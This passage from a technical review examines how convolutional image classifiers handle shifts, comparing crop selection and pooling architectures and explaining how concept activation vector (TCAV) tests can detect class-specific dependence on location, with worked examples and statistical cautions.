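For Δ = 1, this is (83/87)², or 91 percent. The real figure can be higher, because a good classifier often gives the same output for two different crops. The table compares the bound with the image search results, again given as the percentage of photographs that no allowed shift affected.

| Largest shift | Guaranteed | DINOv2 | DINOv2 with crop selection (blob filter) | Alias-free ConvNeXt-Tiny |
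|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 91 | 62 | 95 | 90 |
| 3 pixels | 75 | 41 | 86 | 77 |
| 5 pixels | 62 | 33 | 78 | 67 |
| 9 pixels | 42 | 27 | 63 | 55 |

For labels, crop selection raised DINOv2's score from 93 to 99 percent for one-pixel shifts and from 84 to 89 percent for nine-pixel shifts. Accuracy fell from 84.1 to 82.4 percent because the classifier received less of each photograph. Smaller crops strengthen the guarantee because they leave more positions to choose from, but they contain less information.

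The method needs no retraining and works with any classifier. Its guarantee is a probability across images, so the answer for a particular photograph may still change. The guarantee weakens quickly as shifts grow and covers only whole-pixel shifts. If the crops wrap around the edges, the method is exactly invariant to circular shifts by whole pixels. DINOv2 kept an accuracy of 83.9 percent with this version.

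### Does architecture beat augmentation?

Alabau-Bosque and colleagues (2026) conclude that building invariance into the architecture is a better strategy than data augmentation alone. They base this on a test of four versions of VGG16 on shifted ImageNet photographs. The loss in the table is the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Version | What feeds the final layer | Accuracy | Loss |
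|---|---|---|---|
| Base | The last feature maps, with a weight for every position | 64% | 9 |
| Final | GAP of the last feature maps | 66.4% | 6 |
| Multi | GAP of the feature maps after every pooling layer | 63.6% | 5 |
| Flat | Both the inputs of Base and those of Multi | 67% | 9 |

Replacing the position-dependent weights with GAP reduced the loss by about a third (Final) or almost half (Multi). This benefit seems to depend on removing those weights, because Flat, which has the same averages as Multi but also keeps a weight for every position, lost as much as Base. The paper's abstract combines the accuracy and small size of Final with the smaller loss of Multi, but no single version had all three.

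However, the study did not test whether changing the architecture helps more than augmentation. The four versions differ only in architecture, and none was trained on extra shifted images. They also share convolutional layers from a pretrained VGG16, whose training normally includes random crops, so the results show that GAP helps only for a network like VGG16.

The periodic errors in the paper's own MNIST results contradict its claim that GAP makes these networks invariant "by construction". The study measured average accuracy, so it cannot show how many individual predictions changed.

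Singh and colleagues provide better evidence that augmentation can nearly match a changed architecture on familiar images, but that only the changed architecture keeps predictions consistent on unfamiliar ones. One of their comparisons includes a network labelled "DA", which presumably stands for data augmentation. Its consistency was 97.8 percent on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, close to the 100 percent of the guaranteed methods. On pictures turned upside down, it fell to 84.9 percent, while the guaranteed methods stayed at 100. This matches what Azulay and Weiss found.

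That advantage is firmly established only for circular shifts. For crop shifts, the alias-free ConvNeXt-Tiny was far more stable than DINOv2, which had a much larger training set, so the design change improved stability more than the extra data did. But both models still made errors, and DINOv2 was more accurate in the same test, at 84 percent compared with 75 percent.

### Which repair for which need

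Crop selection is the easiest fix to try for a network already in use that receives ordinary photographs. It is also the only fix here with a guarantee for crop shifts. It suits image search especially well because standard networks are least stable there.

Someone training a new network can add a blur before each subsampling step with little extra computation, and will probably gain some accuracy too. Replacing large final fully connected layers with GAP helps against larger shifts and makes the network much smaller. The training data should include random shifts in any case. These alone may be enough if the network will be used on images that closely resemble the training images, but the test set should then include unusual images, such as those with small, off-centre or partly hidden objects.

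Adaptive polyphase sampling with circular padding and global average pooling is the method to use for data that wrap around, such as 360-degree panoramas or simulations with periodic boundaries. Gaussian-Hermite sampling is an alternative for small images if the task is pure classification. An alias-free network is worth its long training time when movements smaller than a pixel matter, for instance when a camera follows a slowly moving object and the output must not flicker.

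## Testing one concept and one class with activation vectors

A network can handle shifts for almost every class but still depend on location for one. To find such a class, a tester can compare how often a concept, such as stripes, raises the class's output when it appears on the left of the image and when it appears on the right.

### What an average hides

If a network recognises 25 letters anywhere on the canvas but a 26th only in one quadrant, much like the VGG16 in Biscione and Bowers's test, its average accuracy over the canvas is (25 × 100 + 25)/26, or about 97 percent. If one of ImageNet's thousand classes had the same problem, the average would fall by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

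Anyone who tests a network with shifted images should break the results down by class, because this reveals the problem. But a shift moves everything in the image. If a network stops recognising a zebra after a shift, the tester can't tell which of the stripes, the head and the grass the network recognises only in certain places. Moving the stripes alone would produce a picture unlike anything in the training data.

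The alternative is to leave the images of the class unchanged and examine the network's activations. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method for this, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). It works on a trained network without retraining or modifying it, and it can test any concept that example images can illustrate. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) adapted TCAV into a test of location.

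### Concept activation vectors

For each image, a convolutional layer produces a grid of cells, each holding one number per feature map. The activations *a* are all of these numbers in a single list. Near the end of ResNet-50, for example, the grid has 7 by 7 cells with 2,048 numbers each, so the list has 100,352 entries.

The tester collects a probe dataset, which consists of images with the concept (such as photographs of striped things) and random images. After running them all through the network up to the chosen layer, the tester trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups of activations. The classifier multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and a constant *b*, and answers "concept" if

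*v* · *a* + *b* > 0.

The list of weights *v* is the concept activation vector (CAV), a direction in the space of activations. Adding a little of *v* to an image's activations raises the classifier's score for stripes.

A CAV has a separate weight for every cell, like a fully connected layer, so it can give a lot of weight to stripes on the left and none to stripes on the right. This makes the location test possible.

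The probe dataset can be small. Kim and colleagues collected 30 pictures of each concept from an image search engine, which was enough to show that arms mattered more for the class "dumbbell" than the other concepts they tried. Earlier work had found that a network's representation of a dumbbell included the arm holding it. But the classifier should also be able to separate images held back from its training. If it can't, the CAV doesn't represent the concept.

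### The TCAV score

Let *h*(*a*) be the network's raw output for one class, such as "zebra", calculated from the activations *a*. The sensitivity of an image to the concept is the directional derivative

*S* = lim (*h*(*a* + ε*v*) − *h*(*a*))/ε = ∇*h*(*a*) · *v*,

where ε shrinks towards zero. The gradient ∇*h*(*a*) lists how fast the output changes with each activation. If *S* is positive, a small step in the direction of the concept raises the output for the class.

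The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which this happens:

TCAV score = (number of images with *S* > 0) / (number of images).

A score near 1 means the concept almost always raises the output, a score near 0 means it almost never does, and a score around 0.5 means it has no consistent effect.

Any two sets of images, even random ones, will produce a CAV and a score. To guard against meaningless results, Kim and colleagues trained each CAV repeatedly, typically 500 times, with different random images. They used a t-test to check whether the average score differed from 0.5 by more than chance would explain. In one layer of the image classifier GoogLeNet, dots appeared to matter for zebras, but this result failed the test.

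They also tried the method on four networks whose behaviour they could check independently. They trained each network on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written in each image. The captions were always right for one network and less reliable for the others. They then used each network's accuracy on pictures without captions to measure how much it relied on the picture itself. The TCAV scores closely followed this accuracy. For cucumbers, both the score for the picture and the accuracy without captions rose as the captions became less reliable.

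A more familiar way to look for location effects is a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most affect the network's answer. In the same study, 50 people used saliency maps for two of these networks to judge whether the picture or the caption mattered more. They were right 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

### The location test, step by step

Nicolson and colleagues make the concept's position part of the probe dataset. For a class such as "striped triangles on the left", the procedure is:

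1. Choose several layers near the end of the network, but not the last convolutional one.
2. Build one probe dataset with stripes only on the left and another with stripes only on the right.
3. Train about 30 CAVs for each side in each layer. Keep the striped images the same and change the random images each time.
4. Check the spatial norms (explained below) to see whether the CAVs really depend on location.
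5. Compute the TCAV score of every CAV, using ordinary images of the class.
6. Compare the scores for each side with those of random CAVs, and then with those for the other side.

The choice of layers depends partly on accuracy. The classifiers tended to separate concepts better in later layers, and Nicolson and colleagues concentrated on CAVs that correctly classified at least 90 percent of the held-out images. They used more than one layer because different layers can give conflicting scores.

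The last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 is unsuitable because only global average pooling (GAP) and a fully connected layer follow it. The class output is therefore a weighted sum of the layer's activations, and its gradient is the list of weights, which is the same for every image. This makes *S* the same for every image, so the TCAV score of a single CAV can only be 0 or 1. GAP also makes the gradient the same in every cell, so a CAV and a shifted copy of it would get the same score in this layer, even if earlier layers had processed the two sides differently.

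The random images in the probe dataset should have the same empty or covered areas as the striped ones. If they show objects everywhere while the striped images are empty on the right, the classifier can succeed by detecting the empty half. The random images should also mostly lack the concept. This was a problem for Nicolson (2024), in *Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging*, because many of the medical concepts are common in photographs of skin lesions. The classifiers were only 50 to 65 percent accurate with random images for comparison. With images that experts had labelled as lacking the concept, accuracy rose to between 60 and 75 percent, which is still low.

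Spatial norms show which parts of the image a CAV depends on. The tester arranges the CAV's weights back into the layer's grid and calculates one number for each cell:

norm of a cell = √(sum of the squared weights in that cell).

A cell with weights 3 and −4 has a norm of √(9 + 16) = 5. Averaging the weights would give −0.5 and make the cell look unimportant, although both weights can have a large effect on *S*. A cell with a norm near zero contributes almost nothing to *S*, whatever its gradient.

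Averaging the norms over all 30 CAVs is best. When Nicolson and colleagues used ordinary striped images, each CAV's norms formed a patchy pattern that changed with the random images, but the average over all 30 was nearly uniform. When the stripes covered only part of the image, the average was high in roughly that part and low elsewhere.

Another check uses the CAV directly. If a "striped left" CAV depends on location, *v* · *a* should be higher for images with stripes on the left than for images with stripes on the right. Nicolson and colleagues define spatial dependence this way, and found that *v* · *a* clearly separated the two groups.

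For the baseline in step 6, they trained CAVs to separate one random set of images from another. They compared the average score of these random CAVs with that of the concept CAVs using Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to vary by different amounts. They counted a difference as significant if the *p* value was below 0.01. The average score of the random CAVs was usually close to 0.5.

This test compares each side with the random scores, but not the two sides with each other. A direct test of left against right would also be useful, because one side can barely pass the threshold while the other barely misses it.

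### Two conditions for "not invariant"

According to Nicolson and colleagues, the method can show that a network is not translation-invariant for a concept and class if two conditions hold:

- Pixels at different locations affect the layer's activations differently.
- Different cells of the layer affect the class output differently.

Most convolutional layers meet the condition on pixels, because their feature maps shift along with the image. High spatial norms in the part of the grid where the concept appeared confirm this. The network can still be perfectly invariant, since a later layer such as global average pooling (GAP) can discard the response's location.

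The condition on cells is therefore essential, and comparing TCAV scores is meant to test it. Different scores for stripes on the left and stripes on the right are evidence that the output responds to them differently, but the scores can also differ for other reasons, such as where the objects lie in the images of the class.

### Ten images by hand

Suppose a layer has only two cells, left and right, and a single filter that responds to stripes. Each image then has two activations. Their averages over the probe images are:

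| Probe images | Left cell | Right cell |
|---|---|---|
| Stripes on the left | 6 | 3 |
| Stripes on the right | 3 | 6 |
| Random | 2 | 2 |

The simplest way to get a CAV is to subtract the average for the random images from the average for the concept images. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, recommend this for stable CAVs because it needs much less computation than training a classifier. Here it gives

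left CAV = (6 − 2, 3 − 2) = (4, 1)

right CAV = (3 − 2, 6 − 2) = (1, 4).

Each cell has one number, so the spatial norms are 4 and 1 for the left CAV, and 1 and 4 for the right CAV. Each CAV depends mainly on its own side, so the layer passes the check in step 4.

The table lists the gradients of the class "striped triangles on the left" for ten images of that class. The last two columns give *S*, the dot product of each gradient with each CAV. For image 2, for example, *S* is 4 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 7 with the left CAV and 1 × 2 + 4 × (−1) = −2 with the right CAV.

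| Image | Gradient, left cell | Gradient, right cell | *S*, left CAV | *S*, right CAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 13 | 7 |
| 2 | 2 | −1 | 7 | −2 |
| 3 | 3 | −2 | 10 | −5 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| 6 | 1 | −1 | 3 | −3 |
| 7 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 6 |
| 8 | 3 | −1 | 11 | −1 |
| 9 | −1 | 1 | −3 | 3 |
| 10 | 1 | −2 | 2 | −7 |

*S* is positive for nine of the ten images with the left CAV and for five with the right CAV, so the TCAV scores are 0.9 and 0.5. If random CAVs also average 0.5, stripes on the left raise the output for this class, but there is no evidence that stripes on the right do.

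If the gradient had been the same in both cells for every image, the two scores would always have agreed, even though the CAVs differ. With a gradient of (2, 2), for example, *S* is 4 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 10 for the left CAV and 1 × 2 + 4 × 2 = 10 for the right CAV.

Equal scores don't prove invariance, however. If all ten images had the gradient (3, 1), the left cell would affect the output three times as strongly as the right cell, and *S* would be 13 with the left CAV and 7 with the right CAV. Both TCAV scores would still be 1, because the score depends only on the sign of *S*. Kim and colleagues mention that one could use a measure that accounts for the size of *S*. For a location test, it makes sense to report the average *S* for each side as well.

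### Why one pair of vectors is not enough

Image 8 has an *S* of only −1 with the right CAV. Suppose the tester draws another set of random images, whose average in the left cell is 1.5 instead of 2. The right CAV becomes (1.5, 4), and *S* for image 8 becomes 1.5 × 3 + 4 × (−1) = 0.5. The score for the right side rises from 0.5 to 0.6, although the network, the concept and the class have not changed.

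Wenkmann and Garreau studied this kind of instability. They showed that the variances of the CAV and of *S* both fall in proportion to 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of random images. In most of their experiments, however, the variance of the TCAV score stayed about constant as *N* grew, which they attribute largely to borderline images like image 8. If the true value of *S* is zero, even a tiny error in the CAV can make the estimate positive or negative.

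Averaging the scores of *s* independent CAVs reduces the variance in proportion to 1/*s*. For example, if the scores of single CAVs have a standard deviation of 0.1, the average of 30 has a standard deviation of 0.1/√30, or about 0.02. A difference of 0.4 between left and right would then be far too large to attribute to the random images.

But all 30 CAVs use the same concept images, so the average doesn't show whether a different collection of striped photographs would have given a different result. A tester can find out by repeating the test with a second collection.

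Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, propose changing the score instead. In place of a hard yes or no for each image, they use

score = average over the class's images of Φ(*S*/τ),

where τ is the standard deviation of *S* for that image, caused by the uncertainty in the CAV. The function Φ rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when *S* is zero. If τ is 2 for image 8, its contribution moves from Φ(−0.5) = 0.31 to Φ(0.25) = 0.60 when the CAV changes. In the ordinary score, it jumps from 0 to 1.

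Wenkmann and Garreau advise splitting a fixed number of random images over several CAVs to get a stable score. Schnoor and colleagues argue for training a single CAV on all the images instead. They prove that, if *S* follows a normal distribution, a version of their smooth score computed this way has the same average as the multi-CAV score and no larger variance. The two recommendations concern different scores, so anyone who uses the ordinary TCAV score, as Nicolson and colleagues do, still needs several CAVs. The smooth score could reduce the computation needed for the location test, but neither study examined left and right versions of one concept.

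### Elements, a dataset with a known answer

Such a test is hard to judge on photographs because nobody knows in advance which classes depend on location. Nicolson and colleagues therefore created Elements, a synthetic dataset in which they control what defines each class.

An Elements image is 256 pixels wide and contains four objects, each 48 to 80 pixels across. In the standard version, each object has one of six colours, one of five shapes and one of three textures (solid, spotted or striped). Each combination of two or three of these properties defines a class, such as "striped squares" or "spotted cyan triangles", and one image can belong to several classes. A network has to use colour, shape and texture correctly to classify the images well, so the tester knows which concepts should matter for each class.

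For the location test, Nicolson and colleagues added classes that also depend on the object's location, such as "striped triangles on the left". (The paper's appendix describes left and right classes for squares but top and bottom classes for triangles, which doesn't match the results it reports, but the logic is the same either way.) A network that has learned such a class can't be invariant for it, because moving the triangle to the other side changes the correct answer.

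The TCAV scores for "striped triangles on the left" came out as follows:

| Concept in the probe images | Result |
|---|---|
| Stripes anywhere | High |
| Triangles anywhere | High |
| Stripes on the left | High |
| Triangles on the left | High |
| Stripes on the right | Often no significant difference from random CAVs |
| Triangles on the right | Often no significant difference from random CAVs |

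A neutral score for the right side is desirable. A striped triangle there doesn't put an image in the class, but it doesn't exclude the image either, because another of the four objects may be a striped triangle on the left.

The scores for stripes and triangles anywhere in the image correctly show that both concepts matter, but the ordinary test is not enough to show that only one side of the image counts. The left and right CAVs reveal this without the need to shift any image of the class.

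This experiment is mainly evidence about the method. Nicolson and colleagues deliberately created the dependence on location that it detected, so it provides little evidence about whether networks become dependent on location in ordinary training. It also tests only whether the method misses a dependence that exists. To test whether the method reports one that doesn't exist, one could use the same CAVs on a class such as "striped triangles", whose definition ignores location. A network that has learned this class well should respond to stripes on both sides, and a reliable test should give similar scores for both.

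Nicolson and colleagues also found that scores from a ResNet-50 trained on these classes varied with location. This fits the finding by Islam, Kowal and colleagues that location information can survive GAP.

### Photographs with greyed-out regions

Nicolson and colleagues covered part of each probe image in grey, because a tester can't simply place the concept on the left in a photograph. They covered the edges for "striped middle" and the middle for "striped edges". They used a ResNet-50 with standard published weights, whose ImageNet training had included several kinds of data augmentation. Most of their concept images came from Broden, a collection of pictures labelled with textures, objects and other concepts.

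The spatial norms were high where the image was visible, in the middle of the grid for "striped middle" and around the outside for "striped edges". Covering part of an image is therefore enough to produce CAVs that depend on location, even in a network not trained on location classes.

Some TCAV scores also depended on location. For the class "anemone fish", at least one concept scored above the random baseline in one version and below it in the other. Taken at face value, these scores mean that the concept makes the class more likely in one part of the image and less likely in another.

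This is the more interesting result about the model, because the training labels did not mention location. It would also be easy to miss in an average over a thousand classes. But it is weaker evidence than the Elements result, because nobody knows the correct answer for this class. It also doesn't show how common such differences are, since Nicolson and colleagues presented it as an example of scores that differ. And the middle and the edges differ in shape and area as well as location. A grey frame can leave a whole object visible, while a grey centre may leave only fragments around it. Comparing the left and right halves would be cleaner.

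Such a difference isn't necessarily a fault either, because a fish's surroundings may be more informative near the edges of a photograph. The test can help identify a class that depends on location, but someone still has to decide whether that dependence is appropriate.

Spatial norms alone are useful for checking what a CAV represents. Nicolson and colleagues trained another ResNet-50 to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer, and examined concepts that dermatologists use, along with possible distractions such as dark corners in the photograph. For the medical concepts, the norms were highest in the centre, where the lesion usually is. For dark corners, they were high in the corners, at least in earlier layers.

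The norms for dark borders were high mainly at the top of the image. This suggested that the CAVs represented dark borders poorly elsewhere, perhaps because of a bias in the probe images. Nicolson and colleagues randomly flipped the probe images horizontally and vertically and retrained the CAVs. The classifiers became more accurate, but the norms changed only a little. An uneven pattern can therefore come from the network as well as from the probe dataset, and flipping or shifting the probe images can help tell the two apart.

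### A preliminary result for a vision transformer

The procedure was designed for CNNs, whose activations keep the layout of the image. Nicolson and colleagues also made a first attempt at applying it to ViT-B16, a vision transformer. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained version for 50 rounds on the Elements dataset with location classes, then computed scores for "striped triangles on the left" and "striped triangles on the right".

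The scores again differed between left and right CAVs, though much less than for ResNet-50. Nicolson and colleagues say that spatial norms can't be used for a transformer, so the check in step 4 can't be done. Comparing *v* · *a* for images with the concept on each side could replace it, since this needs only the list of activations, not a grid.

The result suggests that the method is not limited to CNNs. But the smaller difference doesn't show that the transformer is more invariant. Both networks had to distinguish left from right to classify the location classes correctly, and a TCAV score measures how many images a concept affects in a given direction, not how strongly it affects them.

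## When the concept test misleads

A network that is exactly invariant to translation can still get different TCAV scores for a concept in the middle of the image and at its edges. A network that depends on location can also get the same score for both. These errors come from the class images, the CAVs, the choice of layer or the statistics, and most of them leave signs a tester can look for.

### Where the objects lie in the class images

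Suppose a layer has one feature map with four cells in a ring, and the class output is

*h*(*a*) = Σ (*a*ᵢ − 1)².

A circular shift only changes the order of the four terms, so *h* is exactly invariant. Its gradient in each cell is 2(*a*ᵢ − 1), which is positive where the activation is above 1 and negative where it is below.

Now suppose the object is in the middle of every class image, with activations (0, 2, 2, 0). The gradient is (−2, 2, 2, −2). A "middle" CAV of (0, 1, 1, 0) gives a sensitivity *S* of 4 for every image, and an "edges" CAV of (1, 0, 0, 1) gives −4. The TCAV scores are 1 and 0, the largest difference the test can produce.

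The scores differ because more of the concept raises the output where the object already is and lowers it elsewhere. What matters is the concept's position relative to the object, not its position in the frame. Spreading the objects over all four positions removes the difference:

| Activations | Gradient | *S*, middle CAV | *S*, edges CAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 2 2 0 | −2 2 2 −2 | 4 | −4 |
| 0 0 2 2 | −2 −2 2 2 | 0 | 0 |
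| 2 0 0 2 | 2 −2 −2 2 | −4 | 4 |
| 2 2 0 0 | 2 2 −2 −2 | 0 | 0 |

Each CAV now has a positive *S* for one image in four, so both score 1/4. (That is below 0.5 only because the ordinary score counts an *S* of zero as not positive. The smooth score of Schnoor and colleagues counts it as one half, and would give 0.5 for both CAVs if their uncertainty were the same for every image.)

The same holds for any invariant function. Shifting the activations shifts the gradient with them, and a dot product does not change when both of its lists shift together:

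∇*h*(*Ta*) · *Tv* = ∇*h*(*a*) · *v*.

The edges CAV is the middle CAV shifted by two places. Every image therefore has a shifted copy whose *S* with the edges CAV equals the original's *S* with the middle CAV. If the class images include both the originals and these shifted copies, the two CAVs must have the same score.

So the class images must be balanced over locations. To compare the left and right halves, a tester can add a copy of each class image shifted by half its width, with wrap-around. The shift should be a whole number of cells in the layer's grid. For an image 224 pixels wide, the shift is 112 pixels, which is seven cells in a 14 by 14 grid but three and a half in a 7 by 7 grid. In real networks, zero padding and the seam in the shifted copy make the balance approximate.

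Nicolson and colleagues describe no such balancing. They also require that different cells affect the output differently. If that means different gradients, which is what the test measures, the condition is too weak, because the invariant function above meets it. Their result for "anemone fish" is especially vulnerable to imbalance because it compares the middle of the image with the edges, and photographers tend to put the fish in the middle. The differing scores therefore don't show that the network lacks invariance for this class.

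The result for "striped triangles on the left" is safer, but only because a network that has learned this class is known to depend on location. Balancing the images between left and right would take them out of the class, so the difference in scores could come from either that dependence or the triangles' lopsided placement. A tester could separate the two by scoring the plain class "striped triangles" twice, once with all the triangles on the left and once with them spread evenly. A left–right difference that appears only in the first test would come from the placement of the triangles in the images.

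### CAVs that stand for something else

A CAV gets its name from the probe images, but it may represent other things that those images have in common. Nicolson and colleagues call this entanglement. They trained networks on three versions of their synthetic Elements dataset. In the first, colour and shape were independent. In the second, only triangles could be red, but they could also be other colours. In the third, all triangles were red and nothing else was. The cosine similarity between the "red" and "triangle" CAVs rose with each version, and in the third it was almost as high as the similarity between repeated CAVs for a single concept.

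In the version where only triangles could be red, "red" got a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", although colour plays no part in that class. The network was probably not using colour, since it correctly classified all 2,374 images with striped triangles in the 5,000-image test set. The high score came from the overlap between the CAVs.

A concept activation vector (CAV) is more likely to be entangled with other concepts when it is trained on examples from one location. The sky is usually at the top of a photograph and grass at the bottom, so a CAV for stripes at the top may partly represent sky. If sky makes the class more likely, the scores for stripes at the top and bottom will differ even if the network treats stripes the same way everywhere. Comparing the CAV with CAVs for concepts that often appear in the same location, such as sky, can reveal this. The remedy is a probe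 dataset in which the concept appears both with and without those other concepts.

Correlations in the images used for the test can cause a similar error. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, trained a VGG16 on photographs of skin lesions, then added the outline of a microscope lens to some of the melanoma test images. The training images did not contain the lens, so the network could not have learned to rely on it. Two CAV-based measures still gave the lens considerable importance.

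In a second experiment, the team added a timestamp that was equally new to the network. The timestamp's share of the total importance was about 9 percent by one CAV measure and varied between 0.5 and 11 percent by the other as the timestamp became more common. The team's own method measures how much of a layer's variation each concept explains after accounting for the other concepts. Its estimate for the timestamp stayed below 1 percent.

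Classifier accuracy, the usual check on a CAV, is a poor guard against all this. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, showed how poor with 148 kinds of object and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. For each object, such as a horse, they proceeded as follows:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier on 50 images with a horse and 50 without.
2. They collected 50 further images without a horse that this classifier wrongly labelled "horse".
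3. They trained a second classifier to separate these false positives from ordinary images without a horse.

The second classifier's training images contained no horses. On average, classifiers trained without the object still detected it with 74 percent accuracy, compared with 81 percent for ordinary classifiers and 50 percent for guessing. The two kinds of CAV had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the CAVs for "sink" and "toilet", two objects found in the same room. Much of what an ordinary "horse" CAV detects is therefore probably pasture.

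Replacing the backgrounds of the test images confirmed this. The accuracy of ordinary classifiers fell from 83 to 55 percent, barely better than guessing. Pasted backgrounds look artificial, which may explain part of the drop. But the accuracy of classifiers trained to mark the object's outline fell only from 63 to 59 percent on the same images, so the artificial look can't explain most of the drop.

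Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also offer a way to see what a CAV responds to in a particular image. The classifier's score is a sum over cells, so one can calculate each cell's contribution:

contribution of a cell = *b*/(number of cells) + sum of (weight × activation) within the cell.

A CAV for stripes on the left should draw its positive contributions from the stripes. For "building", maps of these contributions showed that the CAVs often relied on the upper corners of the image, a cue that other methods had missed. The corners may have helped detect sky and hence an outdoor scene. Because the maps highlighted only the corners rather than the whole sky, the researchers suspect that the network's padding marked those positions. A tester who compared "building" at the top and bottom of the image might mistake this cue for an effect of the building's location.

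The images without the concept also shape the CAV. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) warn in *Concept activation vectors* that a CAV can depend strongly on the rather arbitrary choice of these images. In the melanoma example from Nicolson and colleagues, the CAV for "regular vascular structures" was most similar to the one for its opposite, "irregular vascular structures", when experts had labelled the comparison images as lacking such structures. This pattern disappeared with random comparison images. In a location test, both sides should therefore use the same comparison photographs, covered or arranged to match each side.

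A CAV trained on greyed-out photographs may also fail to describe stripes in ordinary ImageNet photographs, because an image with its whole centre or frame missing is unlike them. This risk remains even if the comparison images are covered in the same way. A tester can check for it by applying the CAV to uncovered photographs with the concept on one side. If *v* · *a* isn't higher for the matching side, the CAV is unsuitable. Covering the area with part of another photograph may work better than grey. Training for the ResNet-50 that Nicolson and colleagues tested included such composites, because it used CutMix, which pastes a piece of one picture into another.

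### CAVs that ignore location

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues recommend a kind of CAV that has the same weight in every cell of a feature map. Training one amounts to adding up each feature map over all positions and training the classifier on the totals. This leaves far fewer weights to fit, and so fewer chances to pick up accidental patterns:

| Measure | Ordinary CAVs | Translation-invariant CAVs |
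|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82.9% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy with random backgrounds | 55.1% | 57.1% |
| Share of positive contributions that lie on the object | 16.1% | 18.6% |

Overall, TCAV scores for the concept "dog" also moved closer to 50 percent, the expected score for unrelated classes. All three measures improved modestly.

Translation-invariant CAVs can't replace the ones in the location test. In the four-cell layer, a translation-invariant CAV is a multiple of (1, 1, 1, 1), whichever side the concept was on in the probe images. The "left" and "right" versions would be the same vector and get the same score from any network, including one whose output doesn't depend on anything on the right. Real feature maps can carry traces of position from the padding, and Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that the corner cue for "building" became weaker but did not vanish. Translation-invariant CAVs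 are still useful before the location test, for checking whether the concept matters to the class at all.

### Layers that disagree

A concept can raise a class's output according to one layer and lower it according to the next. Nicolson and colleagues measured how often this happens. If *p* is the share of layers in which the TCAV score is above the average for random CAVs, then

consistency = |2(*p* − 0.5)|.

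It is 1 if all the layers agree on the direction and 0 if they split evenly. With eight layers, a split of six to two gives 0.5.

| | Elements, small CNN | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations of class and concept | 690 | 96 |
| Average consistency | 0.841 | 0.868 |
| Even split between layers | 5.5% | 2.1% |
| Consistency of about 0.5 or lower | 23% | 14% |

The concept test can give contradictory results in different layers even when its classifiers are accurate. For the class "solid red squares" in Elements, the concept "cross" had a positive effect in one layer and a negative one in the next, although the classifiers for shapes were more than 93 percent accurate in both. In ResNet-50, stripes mattered for "tiger" and "leopard" in the last layer tested but not in earlier ones.

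Some disagreement between CAVs in different layers is unavoidable. Adding 1 to an activation of 3 raises the output of a ReLU by 1, while adding 1 to an activation of −3 leaves the output at zero, so no single change in the later layer can match both. Nicolson and colleagues proved more generally that two CAVs in different layers can have the same effect on every input only if the calculation between the layers is linear, apart from a part that repeats exactly along the direction of the CAV. They think a trained network is unlikely to meet this condition. CAVs in different layers therefore tend to represent different aspects of a concept. In their visualisations of "car", early layers showed box-like shapes and later ones whole sections of cars.

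The tester should therefore run the location test on several layers, chosen in advance, and report the results for all of them. A left–right difference with the same sign in nearly every layer is much stronger evidence than a large difference in one.

Forcing the layers to agree doesn't solve the problem. *GCAV* (He, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) found that "dotted" and "zigzagged" scored high for the class "zebra" in some layers. It combined the CAVs from all layers into one, with training that directly penalises differences between the layers' TCAV scores. The scores are steadier, but agreement between layers is no longer an independent check because the training produces it.

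Averaging scores across CAVs can hide a fault in layers with no later non-linearity. In such a layer, each CAV's score is exactly 0 or 1, as explained in the previous section. If 21 of 30 CAVs score 1, the average is 0.7, which looks like an ordinary result but is the share of CAVs that point one way, not the share of images the concept affects. Looking at the individual scores reveals the problem, and using an earlier layer fixes it.

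### Chance differences and missing ones

A single CAV can have an accidental location bias large enough to flip a score. This bias cancels only in the average over many CAVs. In a layer with two cells, suppose one set of random images gives the CAV (1.2, 0.8) and another gives (0.8, 1.2). If every class image has the gradient (3, −3), *S* is 1.2 with the first CAV and −1.2 with the second, so the scores are 1 and 0, even though neither probe dataset was biased towards either side.

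A tester can measure this effect by running the same comparison on ordinary CAVs, split at random into pretend "left" and "right" groups. The real left–right difference should clearly exceed the differences between these random groups. This check matters most when searching many classes for one with a problem. If someone tests one concept on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and accepts *p* values below 0.01, about ten classes will pass by chance.

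The opposite mistake is to read "no significant difference" as "invariant". Suppose the tester trains 30 CAVs for each side, the average scores are 0.55 and 0.50, and the individual scores on each side have a standard deviation of 0.15. The standard error of the difference is

0.15 × √(2/30) ≈ 0.04,

so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.13. The difference is not significant, but the data are as compatible with a difference of 0.10 as with none at all.

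To support invariance, the tester has to decide beforehand the largest difference that would be too small to matter, and then show that the whole interval lies within that limit. With a limit of 0.05 and the same spread, this takes about 70 CAVs per side even if the two averages are identical. The tester must also do this for the average *S*, because the effects can differ even when the scores are equal.

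The published left–right comparison has this weakness. Nicolson and colleagues rightly say that the neutral scores for stripes on the right provide no evidence of sensitivity, which is different from evidence that those stripes have no effect.

### Moving the concept as well

These controls make the CAV test more reliable, but it remains indirect. Invariance means that the output stays the same when the image shifts, while a TCAV score reflects how the output responds to tiny changes in a layer's activations. The test is well complemented by an experiment that moves the concept within the image and measures the output.

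Moving only the concept would repeat the error made with the middle and edges CAVs. Adding 1 to the two middle cells of the earlier activations (0, 2, 2, 0) gives (0, 3, 3, 0) and an output of 10. Adding 1 to the two edge cells instead gives (1, 2, 2, 1) and an output of 2. The outputs differ even though the function is invariant, because moving the concept relative to the object does not translate the image.

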